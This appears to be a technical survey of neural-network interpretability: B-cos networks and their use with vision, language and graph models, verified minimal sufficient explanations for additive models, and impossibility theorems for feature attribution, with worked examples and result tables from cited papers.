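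The networks reached a top-five accuracy on ImageNet of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter equal to the original AlexNet. They are slower than ResNet-50 (about 155 images per second against 570) because they shrink the grid less.

The scores showed that the network relied on some surprising evidence. It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It misclassified a miniskirt as a book jacket because of the large letters in the picture.

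A BagNet ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Because the logit adds up evidence from each patch, editing several regions that are more than a patch width apart changes it by the sum of the changes from each edit alone. Covering a patch need not lower the logit by that patch's score, though, because the covered patch gets its own score, which may not be zero.

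The network still processes each patch as an ordinary deep network would, so the score for a 33 × 33 pixel patch doesn't show which of its 1,089 pixels mattered.

### How a B-cos unit works

B-cos networks split the logit by pixel without limiting how far a unit can see. They change what each unit computes. An ordinary unit without a bias computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which one can also write as

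wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training can raise the output either by turning the weights towards the input or by making them larger. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, remove the option of larger weights and add a penalty for poor alignment:

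B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and B is a number the designer chooses, often 2. With B = 1 the unit is linear. Since ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), the size of the output is ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B, and so

|B-cos(x; w)| ≤ ‖x‖

The unit reaches this limit only when its weights and input are parallel. At an angle of 60 degrees, where the cosine is 0.5, the output is half the limit for B = 1 and a quarter of it for B = 2.

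The output of a stack of such units is also limited, and reaches its maximum only if every unit's output does. The training objective rewards a high logit for the correct class. Larger weights can't raise that logit, so training has to align the weights with patterns that images of the class share. A larger B strengthens this effect because it further reduces the output of poorly aligned units.

This argument describes the best possible weights, but experiments have to show whether training gets close to them. Böhle and colleagues tested several values of B on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As B rose from 1 to 2.5, the weights the network applied to an image looked more and more like the object in it. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, 93.8% at 1.25, 93.2% at 2 and 92.4% at 2.5.

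### From many layers to one matrix

For a given input, the cosine factor of each unit is just a number. A whole layer therefore multiplies its input a by a matrix W̃(a), whose rows are the vectors ŵ, each scaled by its own |cos(a, ŵ)|^(B−1). Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single matrix:

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) … W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x) x

The contribution of feature i to the logit of class c is xᵢ times the entry of W(x) in row c and column i. These contributions add up to the logit. Unlike a class activation map, they account for every layer down to the pixels.

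The sum is exact only if the network adds no constants, so Böhle and colleagues remove all bias terms. In 2023 they extended this to normalisation layers, which usually add constants too. In some of their small test networks, these constants accounted for most of the gap between the two highest logits, and a map of pixel contributions would have left them out. Transformers remain a partial exception because they add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and the part of the logit that comes from these vectors does not come from any pixel.

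A feature with value zero contributes zero, so in plain RGB, black pixels could never count as evidence. B-cos networks avoid this by encoding each pixel as six numbers: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. The six weights for a pixel also determine a colour, so one can draw a row of W(x) as a colour image.

### A unit with two inputs

Böhle and colleagues call W(x) a faithful summary of the network's computations. For example, if a unit has w = (1, 0) and B = 2, and the input is x = (1, 1), the weighted sum is 1 and the cosine is 1/√2, so their formula gives an output of 0.707. The matrix W(x) is the single row (0.707, 0), so x₁ contributes 0.707 and x₂ contributes 0, which add up to the output.

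For positive x₁ the unit computes

f(x) = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

Doubling the input doubles the output, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, as in the bias-free networks of Hesse and colleagues. The gradient at (1, 1) is (1.061, −0.354). The table also lists the Shapley values for comparison.

| Method, with a baseline of zero where it needs one | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
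|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.061 | −0.354 | 0.707 |
| Shapley value | 0.854 | −0.146 | 0.707 |

All three are complete, but B-cos gives x₂ a score of zero even though setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 0.707 to 1. x₂ tilts the input away from the weights, which lowers the cosine. This reduces the matrix entry for x₁ from 1 to 0.707, so the effect shows up in the score for x₁ and not in the score for x₂.

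W(x) is therefore a faithful summary in the sense that multiplying it by this input gives the output. It doesn't predict what happens when the input changes, because the matrix changes too. Other rows, such as (1.061, −0.354), also give the right product. In a ReLU network without biases, the matrix is the gradient, so it does predict the effect of small changes. The same is true of a B-cos unit when the input and weights are parallel, because the cosine is then at its maximum and small changes hardly affect it. How much the difference between W(x) and the gradient matters in a trained network depends on how well the weights have aligned with the input.

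### Exact sums with unhelpful maps

Pixel scores can add up exactly to a classifier's logit without explaining it. Any network can first compute its logit f(x) and then give each of the n non-zero pixels xᵢ the coefficient f(x)/(n xᵢ). The products of pixels and coefficients add up to the logit, but each of these pixels gets the same score, f(x)/n.

In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) built networks that compute one coefficient per pixel and predict from the sum of each pixel times its coefficient. One version, which used a simple fully connected module to compute the coefficients, classified artificial pictures of shapes accurately, but its coefficients picked out the shapes hardly better than chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte's explanation is that the early layers had already determined the class and passed that information to the later layers. Versions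 whose later layers mirrored the spatial layout of the earlier ones picked out the shapes much better.

B-cos networks can also learn to produce maps that are accurate but hard for people to interpret. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found that a B-cos ResNet-18 assigned large positive contributions to the edges of the photograph for every class, then used the object's features to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The edges in effect replaced the bias terms that the network's designers had removed. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible, and changing the training targets stopped the network from using the edges this way.

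### Accuracy and localisation on photographs

Böhle and colleagues use the grid pointing game to measure where contributions fall. They join nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and calculate the share of positive attribution for each class that falls on the photograph of that class. An even spread would score 11%. The contributions from a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The B-cos network's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one.

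The game assumes that only the photograph of a class affects that class's logit. A unit whose input covers parts of two photographs violates this assumption, because the neighbouring photograph changes the unit's cosine. Integrated Gradients scores that effect but B-cos contributions leave it out, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods on the same network. The grids also contain only photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

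Accuracy fell further for some other designs, by 5.0 percentage points for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 10.3 for the smallest vision transformer. Computing the cosines also made training and inference up to 60% slower in the 2022 experiments.

### Converting pretrained networks

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert an already trained network instead of training one from scratch. They observe that an ordinary ReLU network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases. They adapt the first layer to take six numbers per pixel, set B to 2, remove the biases and then train the network further on its original task. They don't rescale the weights to length 1, so the limit on a unit's output becomes ‖w‖ ‖x‖. They argue that this makes no difference where a normalisation layer follows, because that layer cancels the scale.

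Both changes are needed. A ResNet-18 scored 21% in the pointing game before conversion. With B = 2 and its biases kept, it scored 47%, and without biases 88%. Conversion usually preserved accuracy on ImageNet better than training from scratch:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer original training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
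| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Vision transformer, smallest | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, largest | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

Converted networks reached the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and did so about five times as fast on average. But the strongest ordinary network in the table lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy when converted.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. Explaining its score for a prompt such as "A photo of a cow" gave diffuse maps. They got much sharper maps by giving extra weight to the image positions that best matched the text, but these maps explain the reweighted score, not the one CLIP computes.

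Aligned weights may not require the constraint. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), standard pretrained networks already have meaningful alignment, and a modified backward pass can reveal it without retraining.

Because W(x) is a product of layer matrices, one can also explain an intermediate unit by multiplying only the matrices up to that unit's layer. *FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's features as a larger set of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. The method computes each concept's contribution to every logit and traces the concept back to the pixels. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) uses a B-cos network to match regions of a new image with regions of training images.

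### Language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) convert BERT and two related language models into text classifiers. They remove the biases, set B to 1.5, and train for the new task and the new architecture at the same time. The models represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and a token's score is the sum of those numbers' contributions.

Accuracy stayed within about 1 percentage point of ordinary BERT on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), and fell by 4.2 points on film reviews (IMDB). To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, where a larger drop in probability is better. They masked the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens and averaged the results. These are the scores in percentage points:

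| Dataset | Best post hoc method on ordinary BERT | Best post hoc method on B-cos BERT | B-cos contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Explaining the B-cos model with a post hoc method still gives about half of the gain over ordinary BERT on AG News and about 70% of it on IMDB, so that part of the gain comes from the change of network. But B-cos contributions beat every post hoc method on the same network. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored only 14.4 on the B-cos model for AG News. The zero score in the two-input unit is therefore a possible failure, but it didn't stop B-cos contributions from ranking tokens well here.

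B-cos contributions didn't have the advantage in every test. In a text version of the pointing game on IMDB, they scored 70.3%, slightly below the 71.3% of sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT. However, explaining 100 reviews took 0.08 seconds with B-cos contributions, compared with 37 seconds for the Shapley values.

A large B can make the classifier itself worse. On HateXplain, 49% of test examples with the word "black" had a toxic label. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, while the B-cos model labelled 57% toxic with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues say that stronger alignment makes the model rely on fewer tokens, which can amplify biases in the training data. The explanations may still make such a bias easier to spot.

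### Graph networks

In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) apply the method to the Graph Isomorphism Network, which Feng and colleagues adapted for PolyGIN. The network's sums over neighbouring nodes are already linear, so when B-cos layers replace the layers that transform each sum, every feature of every node has an exact contribution.

The effect on accuracy varied by task. Groß and colleagues report F1, a score of at most 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. It fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for predicting whether compounds act against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 for predicting HIV inhibition. It was unchanged on three other datasets and rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits turned into graphs.

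Three of the datasets come with a known set of nodes that determines the class, such as a house-shaped or ring-shaped group attached to a random graph. Groß and colleagues selected the same number of highest-scoring nodes and measured the overlap between the two sets by dividing the number of nodes in both by the number in at least one. B-cos contributions scored 0.84 on the house and ring graphs, 0.96 on molecules and 0.91 on digits, compared with 0.54, 0.83 and 0.63 for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network. An explanation took about a millisecond with B-cos and 61 to 78 milliseconds with Integrated Gradients.

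This comparison changes both the network and the attribution method, so it doesn't show which produced the gain. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with known nodes measures plausibility, and say that their model is faithful by construction. As in the two-input unit, the construction guarantees only that the contributions add up to the output. For molecules, the network also adds features of the chemical bonds to the sums, and their contribution to the output isn't assigned to any node. The graph's connections get no score either, although they help determine the matrix.

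## Computing the smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

An applicant rejected by a bank may want to know which facts in the application were enough to determine the decision. An attribution doesn't show this, but a sufficient explanation does. It is a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the predicted class however the other features vary within a stated range.

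Suppose the spam filter receives an email with three links and one exclamation mark, and both counts can vary from 0 to 5. The spam logit is 3 and the ordinary logit is 1. If the links stay at 3, the spam logit can't fall below 2, so the number of links is sufficient by itself to fix the prediction. The number of exclamation marks isn't sufficient, because an email with one exclamation mark and no links has a spam logit of 0.

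All the features together are always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal, or smallest, if no sufficient set has fewer features. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that one input can have several subset-minimal sufficient sets. Some of these may be much larger than others.

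### Checking every input in a range

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a range of inputs, and either proves that a property holds for the whole range or finds a counterexample. Testing many inputs can't prove this, because an untested input may be an exception.

Most verifiers work with bounds. With the links fixed at 3 and the exclamation marks between 0 and 5, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 2 and 7. ReLU leaves these numbers unchanged, so the spam logit also lies between 2 and 7. This one calculation shows that the logit stays above 1 for every number of exclamation marks in the range.

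In deeper networks, such bounds are often too loose. If two units both output x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but bounding each unit separately allows anything from −1 to 1. The verifier can split the range of x into pieces and bound each piece. For x between 0 and 0.1, the bounds are −0.1 and 0.1. Modern verifiers also track how units depend on each other, which tightens the bounds. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's size, and the verification problem is NP-hard.

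Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder than checking a single set, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets and each check takes a verifier query. The usual compromise is a greedy search. It starts with every feature fixed, frees one feature at a time, and fixes it again if the verifier can't prove that the prediction still holds. This takes one query per feature and ends with a subset-minimal set, but which set it finds depends on the order in which it frees the features.

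For ordinary networks, research has concentrated on making this compromise faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds to discard irrelevant features without choosing an order in which to consider them, and reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than an earlier method on medium-sized and large networks. The explanations can still be larger than a true minimal one, and the paper provides a way to measure the difference.

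### Why an additive model makes the search easier

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that a smallest set takes far fewer queries to find if the network is a NAM. With two classes, a NAM predicts the first class when its total score f(x) is at least 0. For an input in that class, f(x) is therefore the margin, the amount the score can fall before the prediction changes. Define the worst drop of feature i as

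dᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(z)

where z runs over the values that feature i may take. Each function depends on only one feature, so if every feature has its own range, all the free features can take their worst values at once, and their drops add up. A set S is sufficient exactly when

Σ dᵢ over features outside S ≤ f(x)

For example, a prediction might have a margin of 1.0 and four features with worst drops of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three reduces the margin by at most 0.9, so the prediction holds, while freeing all four could reduce it by 1.8. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the fourth feature. A greedy search that frees the fourth feature first uses up 0.9 of the margin. It can't free any other feature, since even the smallest drop would bring the total to 1.1, so it keeps the first three. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the greedy search returns three features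 instead of one.

Freeing features in order of worst drop, smallest first, always gives a smallest set of fixed features. Replacing a free feature with one that has a smaller worst drop can't raise the total drop, so if freeing the k features with the smallest worst drops breaks the guarantee, freeing any other k features does too.

The algorithm never needs the exact drops, only their order. It has three steps:

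1. For each feature separately, ask the verifier whether the worst drop is below the middle of its possible range, and keep the half that contains it. Repeat until no two features' intervals overlap.
2. Sort the features by these intervals.
3. Search for the largest number of features that can stay free, halving the possibilities with each verifier query on the whole model.

In the example, suppose each drop is known to lie between 0 and 2. The first test shows that all four are below 1. Testing whether the drops are below 0.5 separates the fourth feature from the others. Testing at 0.25 then separates the first, and testing at 0.375 separates the second from the third. These four rounds are enough to separate all the features, which can be processed in parallel. For 30 features, the last step takes about five queries, compared with 30 for a greedy search.

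Drops take longer to separate when they are nearly equal. Bassan and colleagues built a test model with two identical functions and shifted one of them slightly. Sorting took 0.08 seconds with a shift of 1 and 37 seconds with a shift of 10⁻⁷. In their trained models, the smallest gap they had to resolve was around 10⁻⁸. Three verifier calls per feature were often enough once they also used the verifier's counterexamples to narrow the intervals.

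The worst drop measures something different from an attribution. If a feature's curve is high but flat around the current value, the feature can have a large Shapley value and a worst drop of zero, so a smallest set will leave it out. Conversely, a feature with a Shapley value of zero can have a large worst drop, as in the cosine example from Enouen and Liu.

### Results on NAMs

Bassan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 inputs from each of three datasets, leaving out inputs with trivial explanations, such as those that needed every feature. They compared it with two greedy searches, one that goes through the features in their listed order and one that starts with the features to which the output is least sensitive. The table gives average set sizes and run times.

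| Dataset | Features | NAM accuracy | Smallest set | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (malignant or benign) | 30 | 97.4% | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT (loan repayment) | 20 | 94.9% | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (creditworthiness) | 23 | 69.0% | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

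The algorithm was faster on two datasets and slower on FICO HELOC. Most greedy searches on the breast cancer data probably reached the 600-second time limit before finishing, which would make their sets larger than those from completed searches. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order came close to the optimal order, and the greedy sets were almost as small.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the feature's range. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation and gave smaller sets, of 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on FICO HELOC, but the verifier could confirm only 31% and 25% of them as sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a feature's curve. People usually read a NAM by plotting its curves from samples, so they can miss such dips too.

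### Interactions bring the difficulty back

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models that also contain functions of pairs or larger groups of features. A feature in these models no longer has a single worst drop, so sorting the features one by one no longer works. For example, suppose the model contains max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 1), and both features can vary between 0 and 1. Freeing either feature alone leaves the maximum at 1, but freeing both can lower it to 0.

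Finding a smallest sufficient set is provably Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks, even if no group has more than some fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of verifier queries can't solve such a problem, however quickly the verifier answers each one.

The proof turns a logical formula into an additive model. The formula is a list of short conditions, such as "x₁ is true and x₄ is false", and it is true if at least one condition holds. Each condition becomes a function that outputs 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the sum of these outputs minus ½, which is positive exactly when the formula is true. A small sufficient set of features corresponds to a small set of facts that forces the formula to be true, and finding such a set is already known to be hard. The theorem states only that the problem is hard for some fixed group size,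 which may be larger than two.

The first way around this result is a stricter requirement called strong sufficiency. It lets each function choose the worst values for its free features separately, even if two functions then assign different values to the same feature. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three features that are each 0 or 1, an input of (1, 0, 1), and a score that is the sum of f₁₂(x₁, x₂) and f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The first and third features stay fixed at 1, and the second is free:

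| Value of x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so fixing the first and third features is sufficient. Strong sufficiency also allows x₂ to be 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃ at the same time, which gives a score of −4, so the set is not strongly sufficient. Real inputs are the special case in which each shared feature has the same value in every function that uses it. Every strongly sufficient set is therefore sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set.

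In exchange, the total drop is again the sum of the drops of the individual functions. For a function of two features, the algorithm bounds three drops: one for freeing the first feature, one for freeing the second and one for freeing both. An integer programming solver then finds the fewest features to fix that keep the total drop within the margin, once using the lower bounds and once using the upper bounds. If the two solutions have the same size, the upper-bound solution is a smallest strongly sufficient set. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the bounds and the solver runs again.

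The second solution is to restrict which features interact. Refaeli and colleagues merge groups into one block if they share a feature, either directly or through a chain of other groups. No two blocks share a feature, so bounding each block separately can't assign the same feature two different values, and strong sufficiency becomes the same as ordinary sufficiency. In the example, both functions merge into one block of three features. The block's total is 1 for both values of x₂, so the method accepts the set. However, a block of s features has 2ˢ − 1 combinations to bound. If a model has a function for every possible pair of features, they all merge into a single block, so the designer has to leave most pairs out.

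### Results with interactions

Refaeli and colleagues ran both methods on nine tabular datasets, using functions of single features and pairs of features. In the models with every pair, the search for strongly sufficient sets was faster than both greedy searches on eight datasets, but it found smaller sets than both on only four. In the sparse models, the method found the smallest sets on all nine datasets, as the theory guarantees, and was the fastest on seven. The differences were largest on datasets where the greedy searches often ran out of time. On HELOC, the sparse method fixed 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy searches. On German Credit, a loan dataset, the greedy search in listed order finished only 4 of 200 cases in the models with every pair.

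Refaeli and colleagues also trained a standard NAM on four of the datasets. The table compares the models on three of these:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Features in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (8 features) | No interactions | 86.2% | 1.2 | 6 s |
| | Every pair, strong sufficiency | 88.9% | 1.6 | 72 s |
| | Sparse pairs | 87.8% | 1.3 | 50 s |
| COMPAS (13 features) | No interactions | 66.5% | 3.7 | 4 s |
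| | Every pair, strong sufficiency | 67.4% | 6.6 | 26 s |
| | Sparse pairs | 68.0% | 2.6 | 40 s |
| Heart Disease (13 features) | No interactions | 85.2% | 2.8 | 1 s |
| | Every pair, strong sufficiency | 85.2% | 3.8 | 131 s |
| | Sparse pairs | 85.2% | 2.5 | 183 s |

On these three datasets, models with interactions were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than standard NAMs, and on Heart Disease they were no more accurate, although Refaeli and colleagues describe them as much more accurate. Larger groups of interacting features soon became impractical. On the Bike Sharing data, going from pairs to groups of four raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but only 32% of the searches then finished within an hour.

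An exhaustive search on two datasets with eight features each found the true smallest sets, which averaged 0.62 features on Diabetes and 1.26 on California Housing. The strongly sufficient sets were larger, averaging 0.82 and 1.57. On German Credit, which has 20 features, the exhaustive search didn't finish a single case.

For one patient in the Heart Disease data, the model predicts no heart disease, and the method fixes five features: the type of chest pain, the resting heart trace, angina during exercise, the slope of one segment of the trace, and thalassaemia status. A greedy search fixes eight, including four of those five but not thalassaemia status, so a doctor shouldn't assume a feature is irrelevant just because one sufficient explanation leaves it out. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method used strong sufficiency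 for this patient, so a smaller ordinary explanation could still exist.

The method can also start from an ordinary network. Refaeli and colleagues trained one, detected its most important interactions and built a sparse additive model from them. The guarantee applies to this new model, not to the original network. The model's largest blocks had three or four features, and every search finished. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease.

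### Other questions about additive models

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) identify which explanations of an additive model without interactions can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They require sufficient explanations to hold over the whole input domain. They also study contrastive explanations, which are sets of features that could flip the prediction if changed. In the example with a margin of 1.0, the smallest contrastive set has two features, because the fourth feature can lower the score by only 0.9, so one of the others must change too.

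The answers depend on the inputs and the kind of function. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time and "hard" means no polynomial-time method exists under standard assumptions. Splines are smooth curves made of cubic pieces.

| Task | Each feature has a few possible values | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, NAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient set | Fast | Fast | Hard |
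| Find a smallest contrastive set | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Compute Shapley values of the score | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Compute Shapley values of the predicted class | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The first two tasks require each function's lowest or highest value. One can find it by trying every input if there are only a few, or by using calculus if the function is a spline. A neural network can be hard to minimise even with a single input, because its layers can extract the input's binary digits and treat them as the variables of a logic problem. This is consistent with the fast algorithm for NAMs, which limits the number of verifier queries but not the time each one takes. The algorithm works in practice because each feature's network is small, with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units in the experiments.

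Shapley values of a NAM's score are hard to compute when they require each function's exact average over a continuous range or a very large set of discrete values. Averages over a stored dataset are easy to compute. Shapley values of the predicted class are hard to compute even for splines, because the step that turns a score into a class isn't additive.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz suggest grouping continuous inputs into a few bands, such as age groups, which moves a model into the first column of the table. Rounding the weights of a model with such inputs can also make the last task manageable. Both steps change the model, so its accuracy needs to be checked again.

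### How the range changes the answer

Whether a set is sufficient depends on how far the other features may move. In the example with a margin of 1.0, if a narrower range halves all four worst drops, they add up to 0.9. The prediction then holds even if every feature varies, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. If a wider range instead raises the first drop from 0.2 to 0.4, the first three add up to 1.1, and the smallest set contains the fourth feature and any one of the others.

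In experiments, the sets grew when features were allowed to vary more. On FICO HELOC, Bassan and colleagues found that the average set grew from 2.8 to 5.6 features when they let each normalised feature move by 0.5 instead of 0.1. With a range of 0.01, they found too few non-trivial cases on CREDIT and FICO HELOC to report averages. On Heart Disease, Refaeli and colleagues found that the average strongly sufficient set grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features when they replaced a range of 0.1 with each feature's full range in the training data.

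Very small averages can mean that the range was too narrow to be informative. In the sparse models of Refaeli and colleagues, the smallest sets for breast tumours averaged 1.6% of 30 features, or about half a feature. Since each set contains a whole number of features, at least half of the tumours must have had an empty set. An empty set proves the prediction is stable within the range, but it doesn't identify any feature the prediction depends on.

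If the range is wide, the guarantee also has to cover impossible records, such as a borrower with more late payments than total payments, because the free features can vary independently. If only such a record would change the prediction, the explanation has to fix an extra feature to rule it out. A user who knows which combinations are impossible could exclude them from the range and might get a smaller set, but the drops of a NAM's features could then no longer simply be summed.

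## Proofs of what feature attribution cannot deliver

A sufficient explanation comes with a guarantee about what happens when features change. An attribution has no such guarantee, even if it is exact. Suppose income has a score of 1 in a loan model. The applicant may conclude that a slightly higher income would raise the output further, but that doesn't follow. Compare two functions of a single feature:

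f(x) = x²  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. With only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be 1 for both functions. If x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.21 while g falls to 0.88.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. The linearity condition requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties.

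### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution for one input and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Any decision rule this person uses, including a random one, has a rising model on which it does worst and a falling model on which it does worst. The theorem states that the rule's chances of being right about these two models add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

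The theorem has two main conditions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood being asked about, as an all-zero baseline usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning it contains functions that fit either description near the input and continue as straight lines further away. ReLU networks of modest size meet this second condition.

The proof builds two models that get the same score. For a function of one feature, completeness means that the score is

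f(x) − (the average of f over the baseline)

A function that rises near the input and one that falls there can be built to have the same score. In each case, the function's behavior near the input determines f(x) but leaves its values free further away, where some of the baseline lies. A straight line attached there can be tilted until the average over the baseline gives the desired score. A rule that uses only the score must treat both models alike, so if it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one.

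The same construction works for other questions, such as whether the model depends on a feature it should ignore, like a watermark on an X-ray. Tilting the line can give a score of zero to a feature that strongly affects the output near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. This theorem doesn't cover a criterion that is either kept or dropped, because two values are too few, but interactions that cancel out can also give such a criterion a score of zero.

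### Do trained networks behave this badly?

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study average behavior across simple families of models. One family is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of 31% of the models.

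They also trained ten ordinary networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature they tested, they compared its attribution with how the network's output changed when they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which all use only the network's behavior near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, so that result is little evidence about scores for whole regions of an image.

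### Constraints that avoid the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. A feature with value x, baseline x′ and weight w gets the score w(x − x′). Dividing the score by x − x′ gives the weight, which determines the effect of any change in the feature.

The proof also applies to additive models with flexible curves, because the functions it uses are additive and a NAM can closely represent both x² and 3x − 2x². The NAM's exact SHAP scores give only the height of each curve at the input, so the user still has to look at the curve to see whether the output is rising or falling.

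*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample, the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output at the explained input did not already rule out. This requirement is weak, but SHAP fails it for additive models whose curves are decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can change its output within an arbitrarily narrow interval, so knowing the curve's height at one applicant's income doesn't limit its height at any other income. The same problem remains with any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative for ordinary decision trees once their depth has a known limit.

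Polynomial layers don't solve the problem either, since x² and 3x − 2x² are both polynomials of degree 2. PolyGIN's exact scores therefore have the same weakness.

Networks without bias terms do better, at least with Integrated Gradients. For positive inputs, a bias-free ReLU network with one feature can only compute a straight line through zero, which excludes both curves. With more features, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient times input, as Hesse and colleagues proved. Dividing a feature's score by its value then gives the gradient, which predicts the effect of a small enough change. This doesn't work for features whose value is zero, for changes large enough to switch a unit on or off, or for Shapley values.

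Limiting how steep a model can be is not enough to make attributions informative, because the lines in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof can have shallow slopes. Günther and colleagues find that even the gradient is uninformative if such a model's slope can change abruptly, but that it becomes informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also limited.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. To find out whether a slightly higher income would raise the output, one can run the model again with a slightly higher income and compare the two outputs.

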